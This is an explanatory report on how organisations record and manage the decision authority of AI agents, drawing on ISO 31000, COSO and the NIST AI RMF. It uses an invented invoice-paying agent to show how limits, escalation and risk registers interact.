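# How organisations record and manage the decision authority of AI agents in enterprise risk management

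## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as databases, payment systems or email. It can send a customer a reply, issue a refund and correct the customer's record, whereas an ordinary chatbot drafts a reply for somebody to use or ignore.

An organisation that puts an AI agent to work gives it delegated authority, which is formal permission to do certain things within limits and on conditions. Each permission, such as the right to pay a supplier's invoice up to a stated amount, is called a decision right. Each decision right carries a risk. For example, the agent may pay the wrong supplier or pay the same invoice twice. Enterprise risk management means finding, assessing and controlling such risks across a whole organisation, whereas older practice left them to each department.

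Companies usually record what human employees may approve and which risks they must manage in two separate documents. The finance or legal department keeps a table of who may approve what, and the risk function keeps a list of what could go wrong and who must deal with it. This division works less well for AI agents because the engineers who connect an agent to company systems can expand what it can decide without changing either document.

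### How companies delegate decisions to people

No board can run a company's daily business alone. It delegates powers to committees, managers, employees and even outside service providers, as the law firm Werksmans observes of South African company law. Organisations usually record these powers in a delegation-of-authority table, sometimes called a scheme of delegation or an approval matrix. Each row covers a type of decision, divided into bands by monetary value, and each band is assigned to a named position.

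The *Financial Approval Matrix* (2022) of New West End Company, which represents businesses in central London, is a small and fairly typical example of how organisations delegate spending authority. The finance manager may release electronic payments of approved invoices under £50,000, and larger payments need the head of finance or the chief executive. For capital spending outside the budget, the head of finance alone may approve less than £10,000, sums between £25,000 and £50,000 need both the head of finance and the chief executive, and anything larger goes to the board. The finance manager can therefore release £40,000 for an invoice because somebody has already approved it, while a capital purchase of the same size needs two executives because nobody planned it. A spending limit makes sense only together with the checks that come before it, whether it applies to a finance manager or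 to software.

Larger organisations attach conditions to spending limits. Under the University of Auckland's *Financial Delegations Policy* (2021), third-level managers may approve operating spending up to NZ$50,000 and deputy vice-chancellors up to NZ$1 million. The limits apply to a single transaction, and staff may not split one commitment into several invoices to stay within them. Second- and third-level managers may pass on their authority, but only up to half of their own limit. A delegation takes effect only when one person has given it and the other has accepted it in writing. The University of Surrey's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025) is looser. It generally allows people who hold authority to pass it on, provided that they stay within university policy and the delegation is reported and recorded.

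Delegation of authority assumes that the recipient is a person. The University of New South Wales makes this explicit in its *Schedule 5*, which allows only the chancellor and employees on continuing or fixed-term contracts to exercise financial delegations, and excludes casual staff, contractors and consultants. An AI agent falls outside the permitted group. Read literally, such a rule means that an organisation must either keep agents away from approvals or treat an agent's approvals as the acts of an employee who holds the delegation. The second option is workable, but the organisation must decide which employee that is and make sure that employee knows.

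The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets out the principles behind such tables in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, its rulebook for federal managers. Under these standards, management should delegate authority only as far as the organisation's objectives require, and senior people keep ownership of the responsibilities they assign to those below them. Management should also check every delegation for segregation of duties, which means keeping apart the power to authorise a transaction, the custody of the assets and the accounting for them. For example, someone who can change a supplier's bank details should not also release payments to that supplier, because they could pay themselves. If a team is too small to separate the duties, GAO expects management to design another control. Even full separation fails if two employees collude.

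A table of limits doesn't show who does the work. Many organisations therefore add a RACI chart, which lists each person's role in a task as responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted or informed. By convention, only one person is accountable for each task. Ulster University's *Budgetary and Financial Matters* combines a similar chart with the approval table. For the ethical investment policy, for instance, the Resources Committee has final authority, the Vice-Chancellor scrutinises the proposal, and the chief strategy and finance officer leads the work. An AI agent can be listed as responsible for a task but not sensibly as accountable, since it cannot lose a job, explain itself to a regulator or repay money.

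### Who answers when a decision goes wrong

The second document is the risk register, which lists the organisation's risks with their causes, ratings, controls, owners and review dates. An entry might describe the risk of a supplier payment reaching a fraudster's account because of a forged request to change bank details. The control would be a phone call to the supplier on a number already on file, the owner would be the head of finance, and the next review would be in six months. The rating usually combines how likely the event is with how much harm it would do.

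Whether a rating is acceptable depends on risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Boards often express appetite in words ("low appetite for payment fraud"), which are little help in choosing a spending limit. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for a tolerance that combines probability and severity over a period of time. Their framework is for companies that build advanced AI models, and much of it does not apply to a firm that only uses an agent to pay bills, but such a firm can express its tolerance in the same form. A finance director can test a proposed limit against a tolerance of "less than a 5 per cent chance in any year of losing more than €100,000 to misdirected payments".

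The risk owner is the person or body accountable for managing a given risk and, under the ISO 31000 family of standards, empowered to do so. The authorising manager is the person who grants, changes or withdraws the agent's authority. With human staff, the same person tends to hold both roles because authority and responsibility follow the same reporting line, but with an agent the roles can easily be split. For example, a head of operations who wants suppliers paid faster may raise the agent's payment limit, while the head of finance is accountable for fraud losses and hears of the change afterwards.

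Many organisations divide risk management into three lines. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) traces the phrase back to at least 2003, when Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which reissued it on 8 July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. Management, the first line, owns the risks and designs and runs the controls. Specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields form the second line, and they advise, monitor and challenge management. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board an independent view of whether the rest works. For an agent that pays invoices, the finance department owns the risk, the risk function questions whether the agent's limit is sensible, and the auditors test whether the agent has stayed within it.

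In practice the lines overlap. The IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management* describes a survey in which roughly 32 per cent of internal audit leaders had at least some second-line involvement. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the 2026 wording of the second line is so wide that information security and finance belong to both of the first two lines, and he doubts that the model changes any decision a board would take. His point about information security matters for agents because the security team often runs the control that sets what an agent can access, and may also be the team that other departments expect to challenge the result. Still, the IIA has kept the part of the model most useful here through its revisions, which is that specialists can advise on a risk but the first line remains responsible for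 managing it.

### An invoice agent in two versions

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company uses an AI agent to handle 4,000 supplier invoices a month. It gives the agent one set of powers at first and replaces them with another some months later.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays without approval | Invoices up to €1,000 | Invoices up to €5,000 |
| Larger invoices | Prepares them for a person to approve | Prepares them for a person to approve |
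| Supplier records | May not edit bank details | A new tool lets it edit supplier records, bank details included |

Escalation means that the agent hands a decision to a person because the decision exceeds a limit or meets some other stated condition, as with the larger invoices.

Raising the limit per invoice from €1,000 to €5,000 also raises the total the agent can pay without human approval, which is capped only by the number of invoices. If all 4,000 invoices in a month came in exactly at the limit, version 1 could pay out €4 million and version 2 could pay out €20 million. Real invoices vary, so the true sums would be far lower. Approval tables for people rely on the slowness of a clerk who releases payments one at a time, which acts as a partial control. The clerk may also notice that the same supplier has billed twice in a week. An agent with a faulty matching rule can repeat the error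 across hundreds of invoices before anyone reads a report. A daily or monthly cap on the total would help. Some organisations already set such caps for people, such as the University of Auckland, which limits its Vice-Chancellor's unbudgeted capital approvals to NZ$10 million in aggregate in a financial year.

A related weakness is that a supplier, honest or not, can get past version 1 with no human approval by sending five invoices of €900 instead of one of €4,500. Auckland's rule against splitting applies to managers, who can recognise a single commitment. For the agent, somebody has to turn the rule into a check, for example on all invoices from one supplier against one purchase order, taken together.

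The change to supplier records is probably more dangerous than the higher payment limit, although it has no figure attached. Suppose a fraudster, posing as a known supplier, emails a new bank account and follows up with an invoice for €4,800. In version 1, the agent cannot change the account and the invoice is above its limit, so the fraud has to get past a person twice. In version 2, the agent can update the account and pay the invoice within minutes. With only the higher limit, the agent would still send the money to the real supplier's account, and with only the editing tool, a person would still see the payment before it left. Together, the changes give one agent duties that segregation of duties is meant to keep apart, yet a reviewer who assessed them on separate days could reasonably approve both.

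### Capability, autonomy, authority, permission and accountability

A job combines several things that can be separated in an AI agent. An accounts clerk, for example, has the skill to pay invoices, some freedom in how to do it, a spending limit, a login, and a manager who answers for the department. *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, a University of Groningen thesis (Buiting, 2026), defines most of these separately, though discussions of AI agents often conflate them.

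Capability is what an agent can technically do with its model, tools and data access. An invoice agent may be able to read a contract and work out whether a disputed bill is owed, but if the company wants every dispute to go to a person, the agent doesn't have the authority to decide.

Autonomy is how far the agent selects and executes actions without step-by-step direction, and several frameworks grade it in levels. It differs from authority, though the two are easily confused. Under version 1, the agent handling a €30,000 invoice may match it to the order, chase the missing delivery note, query a price with the supplier and fill in the payment form, all without direction, but it has no right to pay. An old-fashioned payroll program has authority without autonomy, because it releases perhaps €2 million every month on a fixed schedule and selects nothing.

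An AI agent's authority is what the organisation formally permits it to do, with limits, conditions and some means of review or withdrawal. The organisation can withdraw that authority without changing the agent's technical setup. If, on a Friday afternoon, the finance director withdraws the agent's right to make payments and nobody changes the configuration until Monday, the agent will keep making payments all weekend.

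Permission needs its own definition, which Buiting does not give. Here it means a technical setting that allows or blocks an action. Suppose that, in version 1, an engineer connects the agent through a login copied from a senior clerk, and that this login can edit bank details. The system then allows an edit that the delegation forbids. The reverse happens if the company raises the limit to €5,000 on paper but the payment system still blocks everything above €1,000. Someone will soon report the blocked payments, but the excess access can go unnoticed until it causes harm.

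Accountability is the assignment of responsibility to identifiable people or bodies. As Buiting uses the term, the organisation assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong, by deciding who will define, approve, monitor and revise the agent's authority. The law can also impose responsibility afterwards, whatever the organisation intended. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement fare policy to a customer. A Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay damages, even though the chatbot had no authority to offer terms that differed from the policy. TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* cites the case as a warning to companies that deploy agents.

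Engineers can measure an agent's capability and inspect its permissions, so a company will tend to describe the agent in those terms and assume it has described what the agent has authority to do. Buiting warns that this substitutes a technical description for a governance judgement. In the invoice case, the company has to decide whether it is willing to let software redirect a supplier's money, and it cannot decide that from a list of the agent's tools and logins.

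### What happens when the authority changes

Buiting also distinguishes changes that preserve an agent's authority from changes that alter it, and lists the lack of this distinction as one of five gaps in current practice. An authority-preserving change stays within the scope the organisation has already approved, as better software for reading scanned invoices normally would. An authority-altering change modifies what the agent can effectively decide. Examples include a new tool, a different threshold for escalation, a wider role in the workflow, and a new way of working with other agents. Both differences between version 1 and version 2 are authority-altering, and the natural response is re-authorisation, a fresh decision on whether to grant the authority at all.

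The hard cases lie in between. Suppose the company keeps version 1's limits but replaces the underlying model with a stronger one. The old model sent every invoice that failed to match its order to a person, while the new one resolves most mismatches itself and pays. The agent's limits and tools are unchanged, but it now settles questions that people used to settle. This changes its authority if authority means what the agent can effectively decide, but most approval processes would treat the change as routine maintenance because nobody has asked for a higher limit or more access. If an organisation re-authorised the agent after every software update, reviewers would soon stop reading the forms. The rule for deciding which updates need re-authorisation therefore has to be selective, and applying it requires a record of what the agent was deciding before the update.

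Three questions therefore apply to any framework, regulation or failure that bears on agents:

- What does the organisation record about the agent's authority?
- Who owns the risk that results?
- What does a change in the authority trigger?

For the invoice agent, a good answer to the first question would state the €1,000 limit, the ban on editing bank details and the conditions for escalation, where the risk owner will see them. A good answer to the second would name a person and give evidence that they can actually reduce the limit or stop the agent. Version 2 tends to escape full review under the third question. The higher limit may well go to the finance director for signature, because limits always have, while the editing tool arrives as an IT change request and the register entry on payment fraud keeps its old rating until the next scheduled review.

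### How many companies have this under control

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Of the companies surveyed, 21 per cent reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. At the time, 23 per cent used agents at least moderately, and 74 per cent expected to within two years.

The 21 per cent is a share of all the companies surveyed, and 77 per cent of them then used agents minimally or not at all. A firm without agents has little reason to have built a mature way of governing them, so the figure does not show that four in five companies that run agents cannot govern them. Other features of the survey tend to raise the figure. Respondents judged their own companies, all of them worked directly on AI initiatives, and Deloitte's method note describes the sample as a view of organisations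 "on the leading edge of AI". However, Deloitte sells advice on the subject, which gives it some interest in finding a gap. The safest conclusion is that in late 2025 companies planned to expand their use of agents roughly threefold, and most had yet to build the controls.

Newer surveys are consistent with this but less detailed. Buiting cites a 2026 Cisco security report in which only 29 per cent of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy. TechTarget reports a 2026 McKinsey survey in which security, risk management and governance were among the most frequently named barriers to scaling AI. Being prepared to secure an agent is not the same as having a record of what it may decide, and respondents could interpret "mature governance" in very different ways.

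One AI leader whom Deloitte interviewed had discovered that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running, because teams had built them without central tracking. A company cannot say what authority its agents hold if it does not know which agents it has.

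## ISO 31000: an agent's authority in the risk register

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), has 16 pages and is meant for any organisation and any type of risk. It consists of guidelines, so a company can follow it closely, loosely or in part.

ISO 31000 contains nothing specific to AI agents and doesn't use the term "risk register". ISO only asks organisations to document the process and its outcomes through "appropriate mechanisms", and a register is the usual choice. A company can still apply the standard's definitions and sequence of steps to an agent's authority.

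### Source, control or risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The company with the invoice agent wants to pay every supplier the right amount, once and on time, and the risk is that it will fail to do so. A risk source is an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk", and a control is a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk".

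A decision right can fall under more than one of these. The agent's right to pay invoices without approval is a risk source because, combined with a forged invoice or a faulty matching rule, it can send money to the wrong place. The €1,000 limit on that right is a control because it reduces what a single mistake can cost. Neither is a risk in ISO's sense. A register line that reads "AI agent has payment authority" identifies a source but no event or consequence, so nobody can sensibly rate it.

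The distinction between a source and a control matters when the limit goes up. If the company lists the limit only as a control, an auditor who tests it after the change to version 2 will find that it works, since the payment system blocks invoices above €5,000 as reliably as it used to block those above €1,000. Yet the agent can now do far more damage. To avoid missing this increase, the company has to enter the agent's right as a source, with its present scope, and the limit as a control, with its present value. Version 2 also removes the ban on editing bank details, which was a control in version 1, and so adds a new source.

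ISO also defines an event as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and notes that an event can be a risk source. On that reading, a manager's decision to widen the agent's authority belongs in the register too.

ISO defines risk owners as "individuals who have the accountability and authority to manage risk". A head of finance who answers for payment losses but cannot change the agent's limit is therefore not a risk owner, even if the register lists them as one. The company can fix this by letting the head of finance lower the limit or stop the agent without asking anyone.

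In a line about putting risk management into practice, ISO advises organisations to identify who makes which types of decision, and where, when and how. This is the closest it comes to a record of authority. For the invoice agent, the result would be roughly the table of powers for version 1. But the line is separate from the risk process, and ISO doesn't tell organisations to include this information in their risk records. A company could therefore follow the guideline faithfully and still keep the table separate from those records.

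### Context, criteria and identification

The process starts with scope, context and criteria. The internal context includes roles, accountabilities, systems and technologies. For the invoice agent, these include the payment system, the supplier database, the agent's tools and the managers who can change them. The external context includes the suppliers, the people who impersonate suppliers, and the vendor that updates the underlying model.

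The criteria state how much risk the company will take and how it will measure that risk. Here, the tolerance from the earlier example is widened to cover duplicate payments, so the chance of losing more than €100,000 to misdirected or repeated payments in any year must be less than 5 per cent. Two of the factors ISO lists for setting criteria matter a good deal for an agent: time, and how to take account of "combinations and sequences of multiple risks", such as the higher limit combined with the editing tool.

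Next the company identifies its risks. ISO's list of factors includes changes in context, vulnerabilities, the limits of what people know, and the assumptions of those doing the work. A team that works from version 1's incident log will find wrong amounts, late payments and occasional duplicates. It won't find a case in which the agent changed a supplier's bank account and then paid a fraudster, because version 1 could not do that. ISO calls for consultation at every step, which helps here because an accounts clerk who has taken calls from people posing as suppliers will probably think of this fraud sooner than the engineer who connected the tool.

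### Why the average loss is a poor guide

Risk analysis estimates how likely the events are and how much they would cost. Suppose that under version 1 the agent pays 3,000 invoices a month without approval, averaging €300, for a total of €900,000. Under version 2 it also pays 700 larger invoices averaging €2,500, which add €1,750,000. The monthly total almost triples to €2,650,000, although the number of invoices rises by less than a quarter.

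If 0.2 per cent of the value is lost, the expected loss rises from €1,800 to €5,300 a month. The extra €3,500 is €5 for each of the 700 invoices that people no longer have to approve, which a finance director might well consider cheap.

However, very different patterns of error can produce the same expected loss. The errors might be small and spread evenly over the year. Or the agent might work perfectly on 499 days out of 500 and lose everything it pays on the remaining day, because one faulty rule affects every payment. One day in 500 is also 0.2 per cent. With 20 working days in a month, the agent pays out an average of €45,000 a day under version 1 and €132,500 under version 2, which is the amount at risk if an error repeats for a day.

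Evenly spread errors cost €21,600 a year under version 1 and €63,600 under version 2, both well below the company's tolerance of €100,000. If the errors come in whole bad days, each one costs €45,000 under version 1, so it takes three in a year to exceed the tolerance. With 240 working days and an independent 1 in 500 chance of a bad day on each, the probability of three or more is about 1.3 per cent. Under version 2 a single bad day exceeds the tolerance, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.998²⁴⁰, or about 38 per cent.

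| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices the agent pays without approval each month | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| Their total value | €900,000 | €2,650,000 |
| Expected loss a month, at 0.2 per cent of value | €1,800 | €5,300 |
| Average payments per working day | €45,000 | €132,500 |
| Loss in a year if errors are evenly spread | €21,600 | €63,600 |
| Chance of losing over €100,000 in a year if errors come in whole bad days | 1.3% | 38% |

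The whole-day failure is an extreme case. Honest suppliers return duplicate payments, and most faulty rules affect only some invoices, so the true figure for version 2 is probably well below 38 per cent. But an analyst who reports only the monthly average has assumed the other extreme, usually without noticing. By the same arithmetic, a total failure takes until the third day to cost €100,000 under version 1 but only about three quarters of a working day under version 2, so somebody has to spot the fault much sooner.

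The 0.2 per cent rate is also doubtful, because it presumably comes from small invoices, and larger ones have more lines to match and are more attractive to fraudsters. If the rate on the 700 larger invoices were 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would be €10,550 a month, double the first estimate. There is no past rate for the bank-details fraud. ISO 31000 lists volatility, sensitivity and confidence levels among the factors to consider in analysis, so an analyst has good reason to report these doubts, but the standard doesn't include a method for quantifying them.

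### Evaluation and treatment

During evaluation, the company compares the analysis with its criteria and decides what to do. ISO gives five possible outcomes: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse more, maintain the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. Maintaining the existing controls would seem reasonable to someone who had seen only the average, but not to someone who had seen the last row of the table.

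ISO's options for treating risk include avoiding the activity, removing the source, changing the likelihood or the consequences, sharing the risk through contracts or insurance, and retaining it by informed decision. They also include "taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity", which fairly describes version 2. If the company handled the wider authority as a risk treatment, it would need a plan with a rationale, the expected benefits, and the names of those accountable for approving it and carrying it out. That would be a proper re-authorisation, with no addition to ISO's text. But few people would think of an IT change request for a new editing tool as a risk treatment.

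The company can remove the source of the bank-details problem, with little loss, by letting the tool edit suppliers' addresses and contact names but not their bank details.

Repeated errors are harder to limit with a daily cap. If we assume, pessimistically, that everything paid on a bad day is lost, the cap would have to be about €50,000 to keep the cost of two bad days in a year to €100,000. Small invoices take up €45,000 on an average day, which leaves room for only two of the 35 larger invoices that arrive each day, so the company may as well go back to version 1.

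An overnight hold might work better. The agent schedules its payments, and the bank sends them the next morning, after a clerk has checked a short list of repeated amounts and unusual totals. If the clerk catches nine bad days out of ten, the chance of losing more than €100,000 in a year falls from 38 per cent to just under 5 per cent, barely within the tolerance. If the clerk catches only eight, the chance is about 9 per cent, and version 2 fails. The case for giving the agent more authority therefore depends on how carefully the clerk reads the list each morning. ISO notes that controls may not always have their intended effect, and the clerk's check is likely to weaken as months pass without an error.

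The company should therefore focus its monitoring on the morning check. It could plant a few false duplicates each month and count how many the clerk finds. It could also track how many payments it reverses and how many invoices the agent escalates. A sudden fall in escalations after a model update would suggest that the agent's authority has widened in practice.

### The register entry

The last step is recording and reporting. This is how the entry might look once the company has adopted version 2 with the overnight hold and without access to bank details:

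| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The company pays an invoice twice, or pays the wrong party, and cannot recover the money |
| Objective | Pay every supplier the right amount, once and on time |
| Risk sources | The agent's right to pay invoices up to €5,000 without approval; its right to edit supplier addresses and contacts; the matching rule; the vendor's model updates; forged invoices |
| Events | A faulty rule repeats across a day's payments; a false invoice passes the match |
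| Consequences | About €132,500 for each day a total failure lasts; unpaid suppliers; errors in the accounts |
| Authority in force | Version 2, amended: pays up to €5,000, prepares larger invoices for a person, may not edit bank details |
| Controls | Limit per invoice; block on bank details; combined check on invoices from one supplier against one order; overnight hold with morning check |
| Analysis | Expected loss of €5,300 a month before the morning check; chance of losing over €100,000 in a year just under 5 per cent if the check catches nine bad days in ten, and 38 per cent without it |
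| Criterion | Less than a 5 per cent chance in any year of losing more than €100,000 |
| Decision | Accept the remaining risk while the morning check passes its monthly test; otherwise return to the €1,000 limit |
| Risk owner | Head of finance, who may lower the limit or stop the agent at any time |
| Authorising manager | Head of operations, who needs the risk owner's signature to widen the authority |
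| Review | Every three months, and before any change to the agent's limit, tools, model or escalation rules takes effect |

Most of these fields follow from ISO's text, but the company added the authority in force, the authorising manager and the second half of the review rule. Without these additions the entry would still satisfy the guideline, but a reader could not tell which version of the agent the analysis describes, or that someone had to reopen the analysis when the version changed.

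*From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), which draws on a survey and interviews with risk managers, concludes that registers and heat maps often take a great deal of effort without affecting any decision. It suggests asking whether a document improves a decision, speeds up its execution, or makes clear what will change when conditions change. Unlike a red or amber rating for "AI payment risk", the decision row meets this test because it commits the company to lowering the limit if the check fails.

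### Is the standard static?

Risk registers have a reputation for being out of date. EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* says that model updates, data drift, vendor releases and adjustments to autonomy change the risk from AI, often between assessments and without anyone escalating the change. EY sells advice on this subject, but its description fits version 2 well.

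This criticism is fair to how companies keep registers but mostly wrong about ISO 31000. One of the standard's eight principles is that risk management should be dynamic. Risks can emerge, change or disappear as an organisation's context changes, and risk management should anticipate and detect those changes and respond in time. ISO also describes risk criteria as dynamic and says organisations should review them continually. It describes the process as iterative and calls for ongoing monitoring as well as periodic review. A company that reviews its invoice agent twice a year without monitoring it in between is not following the standard's guidance.

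The standard's main weakness is that it doesn't specify which changes call for a response. A new editing tool does, because it alters the company's systems and technologies, which are part of the internal context, but so does any of the dozens of small software updates that a company installs in a year. ISO leaves the organisation to decide what is "appropriate and timely" in each case. ISO 31000 has no equivalent to Buiting's distinction between authority-preserving and authority-altering changes, which is one attempt at a finer filter.

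The standard also sets no deadline for the assessment. A company could assess the editing tool a month after switching it on, if it considered that timely. That delay might be acceptable for a clerk with a new spending limit, but an agent paying out €132,500 a day would have paid €2.65 million by then.

### The next edition

ISO is revising ISO 31000. The work began on 11 October 2024, according to *Risk management*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO balloted its members on a committee draft from 7 January to 1 March 2026. In June 2026 the project page for ISO's *Risk management* listed the third edition as a committee draft still under review.

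A committee draft is an early stage. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard, which at least 75 per cent of voting member bodies must approve. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold (ISO, 2026).

There is little public evidence on whether the new text will deal with automated decisions. The summary on the project page repeats the description of the 2018 edition, under which the standard applies to any activity, "including decision-making at all levels". That phrase covers an agent's decision to pay an invoice just as it covers a clerk's, but the summary doesn't mention AI or automation. Standards New Zealand made a draft available for public comment for a limited period (*Risk management*, 2025). A company that already needs rules for its agents has no reason to wait for the third edition.

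### What the AI standards add

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have separate standards for AI. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice on managing AI risk at each step. Its most useful addition for the invoice agent is a catalogue of risk sources, which includes the level of automation, a lack of transparency, and problems specific to machine learning. A team could use the catalogue as a prompt when identifying risks. However, the level of automation measures the agent's autonomy, not how much money it may commit.

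ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, whereas ISO 31000 offers only guidelines. ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments at planned intervals and when the organisation proposes or makes significant changes. This improves on ISO 31000 for version 2, because the company would have to assess a significant change even if the next scheduled review were months away. However, the company would still have to decide whether an editing tool counts as a significant change.

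The next edition of ISO 31000 may move closer to these standards. According to ISO, the ISO 31000 committee and the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI have a formal liaison, and each can read the other's documents.

### COSO on delegated authority

The main alternative to ISO 31000 comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five American accounting, finance and auditing associations. One of its two frameworks, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), sets out 20 principles, including ones on operating structures, risk appetite and substantial change. The framework's summary discusses AI mainly as a tool for finding patterns in data.

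COSO's 2013 internal control framework deals with delegated authority much more directly than ISO 31000 does. Its third principle covers structures, reporting lines, authorities and responsibilities. COSO observes that delegation makes an organisation more agile but also makes its risks more complex. Like GAO, it advises managers to delegate no more than they need to. Under the framework, outside service providers should understand the extent of their decision rights, and authority should go only to people who have shown that they can make adequate decisions, who consistently follow the organisation's policies, and who understand the consequences of the risks they take.

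An AI agent can meet some of these conditions. The company can test the agent's decisions on past invoices and check its logs for breaches of policy. It is much harder to establish whether software understands the consequences of a risk, so the company can apply that condition to the authorising manager instead. Before signing, the manager should be able to explain how much a repeated error would cost in a day.

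COSO's examples also show that it was thinking largely of human employees. In one, a waste management company called Muell AG sets approval limits for its managers "on a per occurrence basis" and requires the chief accounting officer to approve any revision. Requiring approval for revisions would suit the invoice agent very well, but a per-occurrence limit has the same weakness as the €5,000 limit, because it doesn't cap the daily total.

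In a separate paper, COSO concedes that the internal control framework is "largely silent" on who is responsible for specific duties. Its February 2026 guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), is more definite. It applies the 2013 framework to systems that include AI agents and recommends a named owner for each tool, with the authority to make changes and accountability for the results. This role is close to ISO's definition of a risk owner.

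Emett also specifies a trigger for reassessing risk, which ISO 31000 lacks. When a model, its prompts, its data connections or its links to other systems change significantly, a company should reassess the risks before the change affects operations, even if a vendor made the change. Emett recommends "living risk registers", updated whenever models or configurations change and not only at the annual review. Emett also lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated transactions, in which a company loosens its limits until the system handles more than anyone intended.

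One of the examples is an agent that reconciles accounts. It posts an accounting entry only when its confidence in a match exceeds a set threshold and the entry breaks no policy, and it sends everything else to a person. Any change to the threshold needs approval from several parties, a logged record, and a later check on a sample of entries. The register entry above should also include the confidence that the invoice agent needs before it pays, next to its €5,000 limit. If an engineer lowered that threshold from, say, 95 to 85 per cent, the agent would pay more doubtful invoices even though its limit had not changed.

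Emett doesn't specify who should give the several approvals, which weakens the requirement. The head of operations and an engineer could approve a lower threshold, and the head of finance might learn of it only from the next quarterly report. The guidance also has less standing than COSO's frameworks. According to KPMG (2026), the frameworks go through a formal process and set authoritative expectations, while guidance such as this only helps companies apply them.

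Emett advises companies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. The sample entry, for an invoice extraction tool, lists the owner, objective, data sources, model, deployment and criticality. The tool only reads invoices, so its entry doesn't need to list decision rights. But the general list of inventory attributes, which also covers dependencies, versions and change logs, has no field for them either. A company could copy the template for an agent that pays invoices and leave out the €5,000 limit.

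## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its extensions for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Unlike ISO 31000, which covers all kinds of risk, it deals only with AI. It is voluntary, and NIST intends it for organisations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The company with the invoice agent is a deployer because its accounts department uses a model that someone else built.

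NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that produces "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a given set of objectives, with varying levels of autonomy. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, points out that agents fall under this general definition because NIST has no separate one for them. A program that predicts which customers will pay late is therefore treated the same as an agent that sends €5,000 to a supplier, although only the agent can lose money without a person acting.

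NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the outcomes an organisation should achieve into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome has a number, so Govern 1.6 is the sixth outcome in the first category of Govern. Organisations may choose the outcomes that suit them. Once they have a governance structure, they may work through the functions in any order. A companion Playbook suggests optional actions for each outcome.

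### The four functions applied to the invoice agent

Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. Three of its outcomes bear directly on authority: an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6), a clear record of who does what in managing AI risk and how they communicate (Govern 2.1), and policies that define people's roles in "human-AI configurations" and in the oversight of AI systems (Govern 3.2). A human-AI configuration is a division of work between people and software. NIST's *Govern*, the part of the Playbook on this function, describes the AI systems in such a configuration as members of a mainly human team.

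In the Map function, the organisation establishes the context of a particular system. It documents the application's scope (Map 3.3) and the processes for human oversight (Map 3.5), then makes an initial decision on whether to proceed. The Measure function covers testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, including monitoring the system's behaviour in production (Measure 2.4).

The Manage function covers acting on the results. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Manage 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan that includes ways to override the system and manage changes to it.

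The next table fills in these outcomes for the invoice agent. It shows version 2 as the company first proposed it, with access to bank details.

| Outcome | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: inventory | Invoice agent, its model, its documentation and a contact | The same entry, unless the company adds tools and limits |
| Govern 2.1: roles and communication | Head of finance manages payment risk; head of operations runs the agent | The same people; operations should tell finance about the new tool |
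| Govern 3.2: human-AI configuration | Agent pays up to €1,000; clerks approve the rest and make every change to bank details | Agent pays up to €5,000 and changes bank details; clerks approve larger invoices |
| Map 3.3: scope | Pay small invoices, prepare larger ones | Pay small and medium invoices, prepare larger ones, maintain supplier records |
| Map 3.5: human oversight | A clerk sees every payment above €1,000 | A clerk sees every payment above €5,000; nobody sees a change of bank details |
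| Measure 2.4: monitoring | Duplicates, reversed payments, escalations | The same, plus payments that follow soon after a change of bank details |
| Manage 2.4: disengagement | Head of finance can stop the agent's payments | Head of finance can stop payments, the editing tool or both |
| Manage 4.1: monitoring plan and change management | Covers model updates and faults | Should treat the higher limit and the new tool as one change |

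The first two rows would still be accurate if the company copied them from version 1 to version 2, because the system and the people are the same. The rows on configuration, scope and oversight would show the problem, especially the entry "nobody sees a change of bank details", but only if somebody filled them in again before switching on the new tool.

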